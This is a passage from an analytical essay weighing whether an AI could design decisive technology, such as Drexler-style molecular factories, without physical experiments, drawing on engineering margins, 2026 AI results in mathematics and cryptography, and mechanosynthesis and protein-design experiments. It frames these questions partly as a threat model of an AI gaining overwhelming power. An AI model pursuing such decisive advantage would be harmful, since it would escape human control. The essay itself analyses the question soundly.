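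The same approach works for the thermal motion of molecules. The path of each atom is unpredictable, but the average size of its movements follows from the temperature and from how stiffly its surroundings hold it. For example, a probe tip with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre jitters by about 0.02 nanometres in any one direction at room temperature, which is about an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. A designer can use this figure to decide whether the tip is steady enough for a given task.

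This works only if the statistics themselves are predictable. Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems can settle into several quite different patterns of behaviour, or change pattern unpredictably over time. A margin based on one pattern might be far too small for another.

Readers of the essay replied that people cope with chaos mostly by avoiding it or reacting to it. A good pinball player, for instance, tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it. This is a sensible approach for an AI that can keep watching and correcting. It helps less with a device that has to work unattended, unless the designer can build in sensors and controls, which add more parts that have to work the first time.

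### Measuring instead of calculating

Engineers also avoid many difficult calculations by looking up measured values. Drexler notes that nobody calculates the strength of a grade of steel from the laws of physics. Somebody clamps a sample in a machine and pulls until it breaks, and everyone else uses the published value. JCSS publishes average values and typical variations for the properties of standard structural steels, which a designer needs to calculate the reliability index. With these numbers, fairly simple physics is enough to design a bridge.

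Aircraft designers combine measurement with safety margins. According to Drexler, wings stay on even though nobody has a perfect theory of how cracks grow in aluminium. Designers know roughly how fast the cracks grow, what flaws to expect in good components, and how inaccurate their calculations are, and they make the wing strong enough to survive all of these together. Drexler also recommends shielding a device from its surroundings. In his early work on molecular manufacturing, he looked for ways to keep the inside of the machinery clean so that designers would not have to predict what stray molecules might do there.

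dankrad accepts that engineers work like this, but replies that it usually took them a lot of experiments to find components they could rely on. A pipe may be simple enough to get right without them, but a transistor was not, and dankrad expects molecular parts to be like the transistor.

Both sides are describing the same practice, and it changes how premise 2 of the exclusion argument should be understood. Whether a regime is reliably modelable depends on the physics, on what the designer needs to know, and on what somebody has already measured. For example, LDA gets silicon's band gap badly wrong, but this doesn't matter to a chip designer, because the measured value has been in reference books for decades. An AI could use those books too, and would need no experiments for a new architecture made of well-measured parts. For a material that nobody has made, it would have only the calculation.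 Since most measurements are of things people already use, the designs that an AI could trust without testing will tend to be made of familiar materials, which gives premise 3 some support.

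## Whether predictable physics is already used up

The best reason to think that people already exploit the physics they can predict is that prediction usually comes after use. Engineers trust a model once they have compared it with real parts that somebody was already making. This is why the physical regimes they can predict well are mostly ones already in heavy use.

Competition is another reason to think predictable physics is already used up. A better arrangement of ordinary parts is one of the safer things a company can invest in, because it requires no new science and engineers can estimate the benefit before the company spends much money. Rival companies and armies look for the same opportunities. After several decades of searching, they should have found the large and obvious ones, leaving mostly small improvements for even a very intelligent newcomer.

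The head of the nanotechnology company was drawing on this kind of experience when he said that finding restricted domains is not the limiting factor. But he also said that literally nobody was doing the relevant research, and that a laboratory would need years of preparatory chemistry and surface measurements before it could easily start. If he is right, engineers have never had the tools to explore this domain, so they cannot have established that it contains nothing useful. His experience is decent evidence that engineers recognise tractable problems when they meet them, but much weaker evidence that they have already found them all.

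He also gave an example of prediction preceding measurement. The most interesting machine-learned model of atomic forces he had come across was trained on quantum calculations of crystals, yet it turned out to be very good for chemistry in liquids and gases, which it had not been trained on. He still worried that nobody can check such a model where there are no measurements. For materials and physical effects, then, predictability is fairly strongly, though not perfectly, linked to past use.

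### From a regime in use to designs already found

Even if people use every predictable regime, they may not have found every useful design in each one. The fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its component frequencies, needs only ordinary arithmetic. For n measurements, the obvious method takes about n² steps and the fast one about n log₂ n, so a million measurements take about a trillion steps with the first and 20 million with the second. Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out a version around 1805 but did not publish it in his lifetime, and the method came into general use only after James Cooley and John Tukey rediscovered it in 1965.

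The delay weakens the competition argument less than it seems to, because hardly anyone had a million measurements to analyse before computers. But it does show that competition can be expected to find only what people can profit from at the time, given what searching costs then. If either the potential profit or the cost of searching changes, people can find something new in an old regime, and cheap AI research would lower the cost of searching.

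### Layers of abstraction

New architectures are possible because engineers can ignore most of the physics of a part once they know how it behaves. One commenter on *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* gave electronics as an example. To design a transistor, engineers have to consider its exact geometry and simulate in detail how charge flows through the semiconductor. They can then design circuits in a simulator such as LTspice, which represents each transistor with a few equations relating voltage to current. The commenter concluded that an AI would need computationally intensive physics simulations only for the basic building blocks of its designs.

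The layer above the circuit is simpler still. Groups of transistors form logic gates, which take in and give out only 0s and 1s. A processor designer works mostly with gates and larger blocks made from them, and can check the logic without thinking about electrons.

Logic gates are dependable because each one cleans up the signal. In a once very common family of 5-volt chips, a gate sends out at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. The next gate accepts anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything above 2 volts as a 1, so noise of up to 0.4 volts does no harm. That gate then produces a fresh output within the tighter limits, which keeps noise from building up from gate to gate, whereas every collision between Drexler's pool balls magnifies the error. A designer can therefore connect millions of gates in an order nobody has tried and still predict what they will compute.

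The chips that train AI models show how much a new arrangement of existing components can improve performance. They contain the same kinds of transistor as a laptop processor, but in thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel instead of a few elaborate ones. Engineers had been building computers from transistors for more than fifty years before chips of this type became the usual way to train neural networks. Smaller and better transistors account for some of the improvement. Still, companies had been competing over transistor logic for decades by 1990, and large gains remained.

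A new arrangement can also bring in physics that the simple rules leave out. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which opened in Washington State in July 1940, was made of ordinary steel and concrete, but its deck was unusually slender. Four months later, the deck began to twist in a moderate wind, and each twist drew more energy from the wind until the bridge collapsed. Its designers had calculated the steady push of the wind but not this interaction. Similarly, an encryption program can be mathematically sound and still reveal its key through how long it takes to run, because the mathematics does not include running time.

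So a machine made of familiar parts is predictable only if the designer knows that each part will stay within the conditions under which its simple rule holds. This is much easier to check in digital logic than in a large, flexible structure in the wind.

### How many designs there are

The number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the number of parts. Suppose a device has 30 positions and each can hold any of 20 types of part. There are 20^30 ways to fill them, or about 10^39. If a million engineers had each tried a thousand arrangements a day for a century, they would have covered about one in 3 × 10^25 of them.

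People have not checked all 10^39 arrangements, and nobody thought they had, but we can't infer from that number how many good designs are left to find. Engineers can rule out arrangements without checking each one. Once they understand why one fails, they can discard billions of others that would fail for the same reason. Most of the arrangements are also junk, and many of the rest are near-duplicates.

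A large space of designs may contain nothing valuable that people do not already have. titotal described the patent archive as a graveyard of inventions that were revolutionary in theory and useless in practice. Physical law can also limit how good the best possible design can be. The most efficient gas-fired power stations turn about 64% of the fuel's energy into electricity. The gas enters their turbines at around 1,600°C, and thermodynamics sets a maximum of about 84% for an engine running between that temperature and the outside air. No arrangement of the blades and pipes can therefore get more than about a third more electricity from the same fuel at that temperature. Where physical law leaves so little room for improvement, premise 3 is close to true, even if many designs remain untried.

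Where no such limit is known, counting designs does not show what is left to find. Finding out requires searching much harder than before.

### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics and algorithms offer the cleanest test of whether long use by clever, competitive people exhausts a predictable domain. The rules are completely known, nobody needs a laboratory, and a computer can check a finished proof. Talented people have worked on the famous problems for decades, with fame and sometimes money as a reward. If such use does exhaust a domain, an AI working in this one should not have found much.

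AI produced many new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science in the autumn of 2026. *Open No More* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on a single night in October, solving 372 major open problems. Fortnow thought this was more progress in theoretical computer science than in the previous three decades combined, if the proofs held up. By early December, the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, had also been solved.

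These successes came with many failures. Fortnow notes that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which implies that it attempted more than 3,700. Anthropic has described an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, in August, by an unreleased version of its model Claude. The model first came up with 650 ideas, none of which worked. After a second request, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself and got a partial result. Even if good ideas in a well-worked field are very sparse, as the sceptics expect, an AI can fail hundreds of times in a few days and keep trying, as long as failure uses only computing time.

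The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is the result that bears most directly on premise 3. The hypothesis concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements about the variables to hold. The task is to find out whether any assignment meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent to some fraction of n. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi hypothesized in 1999 that no method could do fundamentally better, meaning that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles.

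Theorists had no proof of this, but they derived many other results from it. They believed it largely because many people had looked for a faster algorithm and not found one. The evidence for premise 3 is of the same kind.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was false, as an algorithm OpenAI published in October 2026 showed. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm's running time grows roughly as 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Since log log n grows more slowly than √(log n), the exponent eventually drops below any fixed fraction of n. OpenAI supplied a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker version of the result. Anthropic had independently found its own algorithm. Its paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm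 on 16 October with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. Within days of the announcements, two computer scientists had posted simpler proofs.

### A discovery nobody can use

The new algorithm is useless in practice, however, because on any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory it simply tries every possibility. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the exponent would not fall to half of n until the puzzle had about 10^77 variables, and the real algorithm is worse. Using the settings in the algorithm's own paper, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version is an exhaustive search unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number about 39,000 digits long.

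Engineers have been solving large practical 3-SAT puzzles for years with a method called conflict-driven clause learning. When a series of guesses leads to a contradiction, the program identifies which guesses caused it and adds a rule against repeating that combination. The method can still take exponential time on the worst puzzles, but puzzles from real applications tend to have structure that it can exploit. Fortnow says in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning.

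This is a good example of what the nanotechnology founder had in mind. Engineers found the tractable part of a hard problem and used it, without waiting for theorists to settle the worst case. Fortnow adds that it is getting hard to name a practical problem, other than breaking codes, that still needs a fast method that solves every puzzle of this kind. A sceptic could reasonably say that the AI refuted a belief about what is possible but did not improve the useful designs.

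The October release included a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, which would matter more if it became practical. The standard method takes n³, and the previous theoretical record was about n^2.37. Matrix operations are also why the time for an ordinary DFT calculation grows as the cube of the system's size. With an exponent of 2.25 and no other change, the two-year calculation for ten thousand electrons would take about 22 days. That speedup is unlikely in practice, because the record-setting algorithms of the past few decades have had so much overhead that nobody uses them on real matrices. Still, the result shows that the theoretical exponent could be lowered further than anyone had managed.

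### Cryptography

Code-breaking is the exception Fortnow mentions, and the competition argument should be strongest there. Cryptographers publish their algorithms and invite others to attack them, and governments and criminals have strong reasons to try. An algorithm becomes a standard only after it has survived years of such attacks, so a weakness that somebody could find by thought alone should be very rare.

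On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies have not published their methods. They say there is no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and are not affected. Both had planned to move their own systems to those standards over several years, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

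This is harder to reconcile with premise 3 than the 3-SAT result is. The rules were fully known, the rewards for finding a weakness were large, and many capable people were looking, yet what remained to be found was important enough that two companies changed their plans. An intelligence agency may have already found the same weaknesses and kept quiet. In that case competition did work, but an outside observer could not have known that from the public record, which is what people rely on when they argue that a field is used up.

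An earlier result is weaker evidence because it concerns a proposed algorithm, which fewer people had a reason to attack than one in daily use. In July Anthropic reported that Claude, which had previously found programmers' mistakes in encryption software, could now find flaws in the algorithms themselves. One was in HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that HAWK was well along in the evaluation for a future standard but nobody had adopted it, and that the attack still takes exponential time. The attack roughly halves the number of "bits", which in general means taking the square root of the number of steps. This is a large reduction, since an attack that needed 2^128 steps would need 2^64.

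In a 2023 discussion of titotal's work on the limits of computation, one participant agreed that a superintelligence might produce technology that looks like magic, but said it would not break RSA, a widely used encryption method, for the same reason it could not beat a person at tic-tac-toe: "superintelligences won't beat math." The prediction about RSA has held so far. The Financial Times reported that the new findings do not break RSA-2048, the version common in online finance.

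Still, the comparison with tic-tac-toe is wrong. Anyone can list all of the fewer than 400,000 possible games of tic-tac-toe and confirm that a careful player never loses. Nobody has a comparable proof for RSA. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number, and people believe this is difficult because they have tried and failed. A proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. No intelligence can do what a theorem shows to be impossible, but much of what people call the limits of mathematics consists of things that nobody has managed to do, and the list of those became much shorter in 2026.

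The 3-SAT algorithm left other problems open. It gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow tells readers not to expect AI to settle P versus NP soon, though he admits he has been too pessimistic before. In 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, but less than five years later it was finding proofs by itself.

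For both major discoveries, two companies reached the result at about the same time. When a new ability to search opens up an old field, anyone with that ability can find the same things. A surprising design in a familiar regime may therefore not be exclusive to the organisation that finds it.

### How far this carries over to hardware

A computer can check whether a proof is right with very little computation, but a design for a physical device has to be tested in a simulation that is slightly wrong. The more designs the AI searches, the more the simulation's errors matter. Suppose an AI simulates a million designs that are in fact equally good, and each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5%. The top-scoring design will look about 24% better than it really is, because the search selects the largest favourable error.

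The search can still be useful. If the designs' real performance also varies with a standard deviation of 5%, the winner will look about 34% better than average and actually be about 17% better. The AI can correct for this in advance if it knows how large its errors usually are, which again depends on somebody having compared the simulator with real devices. But it can't take the best-looking candidate at face value, as it could with a checked proof.

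The results from mathematics therefore carry over best to hardware that can be simulated almost exactly, and digital logic is the clearest case. In 2025 Google announced that AlphaEvolve, its AI system for improving programs, had found unnecessary bits in a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit, and that the simplified version would go into a future AI chip. Engineers could confirm that the new circuit gave the same answers before anyone manufactured it. Even a circuit that specialists had worked on for years could still be improved, though this was a small saving in a familiar device.

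Antennas are almost as favourable, since the equations of electromagnetism are exact for this purpose and the properties of metal wire are well known. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas designed by a computer. Using a process similar to natural selection, the computer repeatedly altered a bent wire and kept the shapes that did best in simulation. The result looked like a mangled paper clip, which few engineers would have drawn, and it outperformed a conventional antenna in tests. But engineers built and measured prototypes before the launch, so the case is better evidence that good designs remain to be found in well-understood physics than that an AI could skip the tests.

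Neither example is close to decisive, and both are the kind of improvement we would expect from premise 4. They are also successes that people chose to publicise, so they are weak evidence of how often such searches fail. The carry-over is weakest for devices made of unmeasured materials, where the simulator's errors are largest and least known.

How much a better design could improve a device depends on the device. A power station is already within a third of its limit. Computing is much further from its limit. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules in theory, and the operations in today's chips use many thousands of times more. Rearranging existing transistors would recover only part of that difference, since each transistor needs a certain amount of energy to switch however it is connected. A better algorithm can reduce how often the transistors switch,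 and for most tasks nobody knows the minimum number of switches needed.

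## Whether decisive technology needs poorly predicted physics

A designer who has to allow for prediction errors gives up part of the improvement physics permits. Suppose physics allows a device H times better than existing technology, but the margins for error make it M times worse than that. The device is then H/M times better than existing technology. If H is 100, the device is still ten times better when M is 10, but no better when M is 100.

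M should include only the safety margin beyond what existing technology already has. Whether a tenfold advantage is decisive depends on what it is an advantage in. A lamp ten times more efficient would sell well, but a factory that copies itself ten times faster than any rival's could change the balance of power.

In these terms, premise 4 of the exclusion argument is the claim that H/M is never large enough to be decisive. Physics allows large improvements in some regimes, so a sceptic has to argue that M is also large in those regimes. But no law requires M to be large when H is, since H depends on what physics permits and M on how well anyone can predict the quantities that matter. Drexler's example, the orbital rocket, had a large H and a small M.

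The formula works when a cautious design is just slower or heavier than a bold one. But if a wrong prediction means that a chemical reaction ruins the part, the formula fails because extra weight will not help. The designer has to find a different reaction whose outcome is more certain.

Molecular manufacturing is the hardest case for premise 4, because its proponents claim a very large H while relying only on known physics.

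### What *Nanosystems* claims

Open Philanthropy reproduces the list of capabilities that Drexler considered feasible in *Nanosystems*. Some of them compare with today's technology roughly as follows:

| | Drexler's figure | Rough figure today |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a production system to double | under 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) | about 23 years for the world economy |
| Strength of large components | over 50 billion pascals | about 7 billion for strong carbon fibre |
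| Energy lost per logic operation | under 10^-21 joules | about 10^-18 joules |
| Time for a logic gate to switch | about 10^-10 seconds | 10^-12 to 10^-11 seconds |
| Power of electric motors per cubic metre | over 10^15 watts | about 10^7 watts |

The improvement is very uneven. Drexler's mechanical logic gates would be slower than today's transistors but would waste about a thousand times less energy. They could use less energy than the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit, because that minimum does not apply to a gate that never erases information.

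Drexler tried to keep these figures conservative. According to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024), he preferred rejecting a workable design to accepting an unworkable one. He also left out very small electronic devices, because quantum effects make them hard to model. He assumed a working stress for diamond of 10 billion pascals, a fifth of the strength in the table, so M for strength is about 5. Such parts could still carry around 30 times the stress at which ordinary structural steel begins to stretch permanently. The improvement on carbon fibre would be much smaller.

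The doubling time matters most for an argument about power. Drexler calculated that a one-kilogram system could make a kilogram of products in about an hour, giving off 1.1 kilowatts of heat, but his headline figure is 10,000 seconds, nearly three times as long. If further errors made the system 10 times slower than the headline figure, it would double every 28 hours and grow a thousandfold in 12 days. If they made it 100 times slower, thousandfold growth would take just under four months. They would have to make it about 300 times slower to match the estimated five-week doubling time of the self-copying robot factories described earlier.

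If these figures are even roughly right, margins alone are not enough to support premise 4. But the doubling time is for a whole factory, and it assumes that a huge number of parts work together. A kilogram of diamond has about 5 × 10^25 atoms. One device adding a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years to place them all, so finishing in an hour would take about 10^16 devices working in parallel. Drexler proposes convergent assembly, in which tiny machines make small blocks, larger machines join those into bigger blocks, and so on until the product is finished. Rintamaki was sceptical of the calculation because nobody is close to building such a system.

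Rintamaki, who was planning experiments in the field, concluded that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if the results would not be as fast or strong as Drexler suggests in the book. He objected that Drexler often treats materials as continuous, although this approximation fails in parts only a few atoms thick, and that researchers later found more kinds of friction in mechanical computers than Drexler had counted. He also found the motor figure hard to believe for anything large. Drexler's own cooling systems could remove about 10^11 watts per cubic metre, so a solid block of his motors would have to waste less than one part in 10,000 of its power to avoid overheating.

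Official reviews were less detailed. According to Open Philanthropy, a report from the US National Academy of Sciences did not identify specific technical flaws in Drexler's calculations, but said that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". In the terms used here, the committee accepted that H might be large and declined to estimate M. The Royal Society was dismissive in its own report, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy thought the report mostly criticized an older idea of Drexler's, in which small mobile "assemblers" build almost anything atom by atom.

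### Why stiffness helps

Drexler's best reason for expecting M to be small is that his machines would be stiff. Heat makes every part jitter, and for a part that behaves like a spring the average energy of this motion is fixed by the temperature. The typical displacement in any one direction is

σ = √(kT/s)

where s is the stiffness and kT is the same measure of thermal energy as before, about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, this gives the 0.02 nanometres mentioned earlier. A floppy molecule with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre would move by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the length of a typical chemical bond.

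Suppose a tool has to stay within 0.1 nanometres of its target to bond to the right atom. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, it would stray further than this in a given direction about once in 1.2 million attempts. If the designer had overestimated the stiffness by a factor of two, the rate would rise to one in 2,000. Aiming for 20 newtons per metre would be a modest precaution against such a large error, and would keep the rate at one in 1.2 million if the error occurred.

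Stiffness also reduces the effect of errors in the calculated forces. If a model gets the force on a part wrong by 0.1 billionths of a newton, a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre ends up 0.01 nanometres from where the designer expected, while the floppy molecule ends up a nanometre away. Rintamaki accepts Drexler's conclusion that stiff structures are much less sensitive to modelling errors than most molecular systems are. However, the argument assumes that parts keep their shape, so it doesn't cover chemical reactions, which involve breaking bonds.

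### The founder's objection

The head of the nanotechnology company accepts that fast calculations are good enough for designing large, rigid, slow parts, but he objects that they are not good enough for the mechanosynthesis needed to make those parts.

He says that simulating these reactions adequately would need methods whose computing time grows as the seventh power of the number of electrons, and that nobody writes such programs because they couldn't handle anything larger than helium. His company's experiments rarely matched the simulations it could run, even when those took weeks. He also says that some of the reactions Freitas and Merkle planned didn't go as predicted once there was money to try them.

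Surfaces are another difficulty. Atoms on the surface of silicon or gold rearrange into patterns different from those inside the crystal. According to the founder, the less computationally demanding methods do not predict these patterns, and anyone building on a surface has to account for them.

Nobody has the measurements of mechanosynthesis needed to address this problem as AlphaFold's makers did, by training a faster model on reliable examples. The founder does not trust calculated data as a substitute, because without experiments nobody knows which approximations are safe. He also says that DFT leaves out van der Waals forces, which he thinks the most useful designs depend on both to be made and to work. In terms of the H/M test, he is claiming that M is small only for machines that nobody can make.

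Some of this is too pessimistic. Chemists routinely use methods whose computing time grows as the seventh power of a molecule's size, even for molecules with dozens of atoms. A tool tip and the patch of surface beside it are not much larger. Methods of this kind supplied most of the training data for Skala, the machine-learned functional described earlier, so calculated data can be good enough to learn from. But the data is least reliable for unusual, partly broken bonds, and mechanosynthesis consists of making and breaking such bonds.

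### Van der Waals forces

Van der Waals attraction comes from momentary fluctuations in a molecule's electrons that make one side slightly more negative than the other. This shifts the electrons of a neighbouring molecule into a matching pattern, so the two attract. The attraction energy between two atoms falls off as the sixth power of the distance between them.

The founder is right that the simpler versions of DFT miss this attraction. They calculate each point's contribution to the energy from the electrons at or very near that point, so they give no such attraction between molecules whose electron clouds do not overlap. But for about twenty years, chemists have corrected this by adding a separate attraction between every pair of atoms, with strengths taken from more accurate calculations. They fade it out at short distances, where DFT already accounts for the interaction. The correction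 takes almost no extra computing time. Even the fast mechanical models that the founder recommends for rigid parts include a van der Waals term.

The accuracy of the corrected methods depends on what they are used to calculate. QUID, a benchmark from 2025, contains 170 pairs of molecules that attract each other in ways typical of a drug and its target. Two very different high-accuracy methods gave binding energies within 0.5 kcal/mol, or about 0.02 eV, of each other. Several versions of DFT with the correction also predicted these energies well, but they gave different sizes and directions for the van der Waals forces on individual atoms. Models that need less computation did badly when the molecules were not at their preferred distance, and parts that slide past one another spend most of their time away from that distance.

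Larger molecules were harder. In 2021 Yasmine Al-Hamdani and colleagues found that two of the most trusted methods differed by up to 8 kcal/mol for some large complexes. In 2025 Tobias Schäfer and colleagues traced the disagreement to an approximation in one of the methods and showed how to correct it. They did this entirely by calculation, which is some evidence against the founder's view that only laboratory experiments can show which approximations to trust. But experts had relied on the approximation for years, and it was least accurate for big flat surfaces like those a molecular machine would have.

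In a finished machine, van der Waals attraction is mostly a load that the parts must bear. A designer whose estimate of the attraction between two sliding surfaces may be off by 20% can stiffen the parts that hold them, as a structural engineer allows for wind. The founder's argument is stronger for manufacture, where an error can change which bond breaks, but recent experiments suggest that van der Waals forces are not the main difficulty there either.

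### Moving atoms in the laboratory

When titotal reviewed the experiments in 2023, there were few results to report. In 1990 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's initials with xenon atoms on a nickel surface cooled to about four degrees above absolute zero (4 K). Xenon atoms barely stick to the metal, so sliding them around formed no strong chemical bonds. In 2003 a Japanese group went further, using purely mechanical force at 78 K to remove single silicon atoms from a silicon surface and put them back.

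Placing carbon on diamond had looked doubtful even in simulation. When Freitas and Merkle's collaborators simulated the atoms in motion, a tip containing germanium failed to leave the carbon behind in four out of five runs, and a tip containing silicon failed every time. A later paper reported that the germanium tip worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The tips could also fuse if they touched. After the experimental group gave up on diamond, it moved to silicon and operated a tiny mechanical switch on the surface, but it didn't deposit any atoms. titotal concluded that the research was fairly dead and guessed that factories of Drexler's kind were at least 60 years away at that rate.

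However, the work had continued inside a company, the Nanofactory Corporation. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, it was already working on diamond-based nanotechnology in 2008, and a Canadian banknote printer bought it in 2017. The company, now called CBN Nano Technologies, has published papers since late 2025, with Freitas and Merkle among the co-authors.

Its method inverts the scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. The exact arrangement of atoms at the end of the tip is usually unknown, which makes controlled chemistry difficult. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) instead moved a silicon chip with a flat, clean end over a surface scattered with tall molecules. Each molecule serves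 both as a tip that images the chip and as a tool for building on the chip's flat end.

Each tool is a small cage of atoms with three legs that grip the surface and a pair of carbon atoms on top, capped with iodine. The operator removes the iodine with a voltage, which leaves the carbon highly reactive, and lines the tool up with the chosen site. The operator then turns off the voltage and brings the chip and tool together, going 0.05 nanometres further on each attempt and then taking a new image to check for any change.

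The team first used this to pull single hydrogen atoms off the chip. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues then placed pairs of carbon atoms on hydrogen-covered silicon at 4 K, after removing two hydrogen atoms to make room for each pair (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). Blue, Morin and colleagues worked on bare silicon and also removed silicon atoms (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026).

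| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared, hydrogen-covered silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
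| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

Placing a pair of carbon atoms, which titotal said had proved too hard, is now fairly reliable on silicon, but nobody has reported doing it on diamond. The structures are also still tiny. The largest carbon pattern that Cowie and colleagues show is an X of 18 atoms. Completing all four carbon steps in the table, which produces two chains with eight carbon atoms in total, would succeed about 70% of the time at these rates.

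The results fit the founder's account of the prediction problem quite well. Cowie and colleagues calculated that breaking the carbon pair's bond to the tool takes 5.200 eV, and breaking its bond to the silicon takes 5.139 eV. On those figures, the silicon bond should break slightly more easily, leaving the carbon on the tool. In the experiments, the tool's bond usually broke instead. A fuller simulation, which followed the atoms as the surfaces moved apart, produced the right outcome, but the team presents it as an explanation of the results, not a forecast. The outcome was hard to predict because the two strong chemical bonds were almost equal in strength, and the van der Waals correction already included in the calculations did not resolve this difficulty.

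The redesigned tool supports Drexler's strategy better. On bare silicon, the original tool often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip when the team wanted it to leave carbon behind. Blue and colleagues then designed a tool to remove silicon every time. They replaced the germanium atom that held the carbon pair with another carbon atom, which they calculated would strengthen the bond from about 5.2 to 5.5 eV. They expected the stronger bond to favour removing silicon, and the new tool removed it in all 63 attempts at 4 K and all 100 at 77 K. They had also shortened the tool's legs, so the bond may not explain the whole improvement. Still, they got a dependable result by choosing a reaction with a wider energy difference, using the same kind of calculation that could not predict the outcome when the energies were nearly equal.

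Some of the chemistry of mechanosynthesis is predictable. A conservative designer can look for reactions with large energy differences, and at least one such search has worked. But the designer could not have used the energy calculation to come up with the microscope method itself, or to discover that covering the silicon with hydrogen would hold its atoms in place. Cowie and colleagues saw at most one silicon atom come loose in 351 attempts on the covered surface, whereas silicon atoms often came loose on the bare surface.

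### Machines that live outdoors

One critic with a detailed knowledge of biochemistry has attacked a more ambitious idea, often called "grey goo", in which self-replicating microscopic machines live in the open and outcompete bacteria. Most of the objections concern conditions that such a machine could not maintain. It could not melt metal to shape it, because heat leaks away too quickly at that scale. Metal added atom by atom in air or water would turn into oxide or hydroxide. Without a liquid inside, the parts would stick together, and a vacuum would leak every time the machine took in material.

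Building diamond at ordinary temperatures takes chemicals so reactive that they would destroy any enzyme. There is also no gentle way to remove carbon atoms from it, so it is hard to see how a machine with a diamond shell would open up to divide. The critic also argues that controlled chemistry needs flexible molecules, because an enzyme works by changing shape around whatever it holds. If a machine needs enzymes, it also needs the apparatus that makes them, and the rigid arms become a burdensome addition to an ordinary cell.

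These are good reasons to doubt Yudkowsky's "diamondoid bacteria". Rintamaki also mentions a calculation by Freitas that such replicators would give off enough heat for people to detect them. But most of the objections don't apply to a factory, which can keep its machinery in one large sealed vacuum chamber and bring in purified chemicals and electricity from outside. CBN's tools are fairly rigid and place carbon without any enzyme, though the team has to take a new image to check whether each reaction has worked, which a working enzyme doesn't require.

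The largest advantage of Drexler's machines would be what they could make, rather than how fast they could copy themselves. A gut bacterium in rich broth can double in 20 minutes, about eight times faster than his production system. But his factory could make computers or aircraft, which no bacterium can. Any decisive advantage would come from the factory's products, so its machinery would not have to survive in the open.

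### Choosing proteins that are easy to predict

Yudkowsky's route starts with proteins, which laboratories can already make to order. He relied on proteins chosen to fold predictably, but dankrad objected that a protein's shape is not the same as its function. Another participant in the discussion of *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* added that AlphaFold 2 still has regions of low confidence, does worse on long loops, and did not solve how proteins interact.

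Protein designers have since tested both claims, and Yudkowsky was right about shape. They now regularly produce proteins that are unlike any in nature and whose measured structures closely match the computer model. These proteins tend to be compact and very stable, because designers select for those traits.

The simplest useful function for a designed protein is sticking to a chosen target. In 2023, researchers tested fewer than a hundred designs from RFdiffusion, an AI system that generates protein shapes, against each of five targets, and 19% of the designs stuck. In 2025, BindCraft, another system, averaged 46%, ranging from 10% to 100% across targets. Earlier methods had often needed thousands of designs to find one that worked.

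Enzymes are harder, because they have to hold a molecule in exactly the right position and help it react. In 2023 David Baker's laboratory designed new luciferases, the enzymes that make fireflies glow. Three of the 7,648 designs in the first round worked (0.04%). After testing these and learning from the three that worked, the team designed enzymes for a different light-producing chemical, and two of 46 worked (about 4%).

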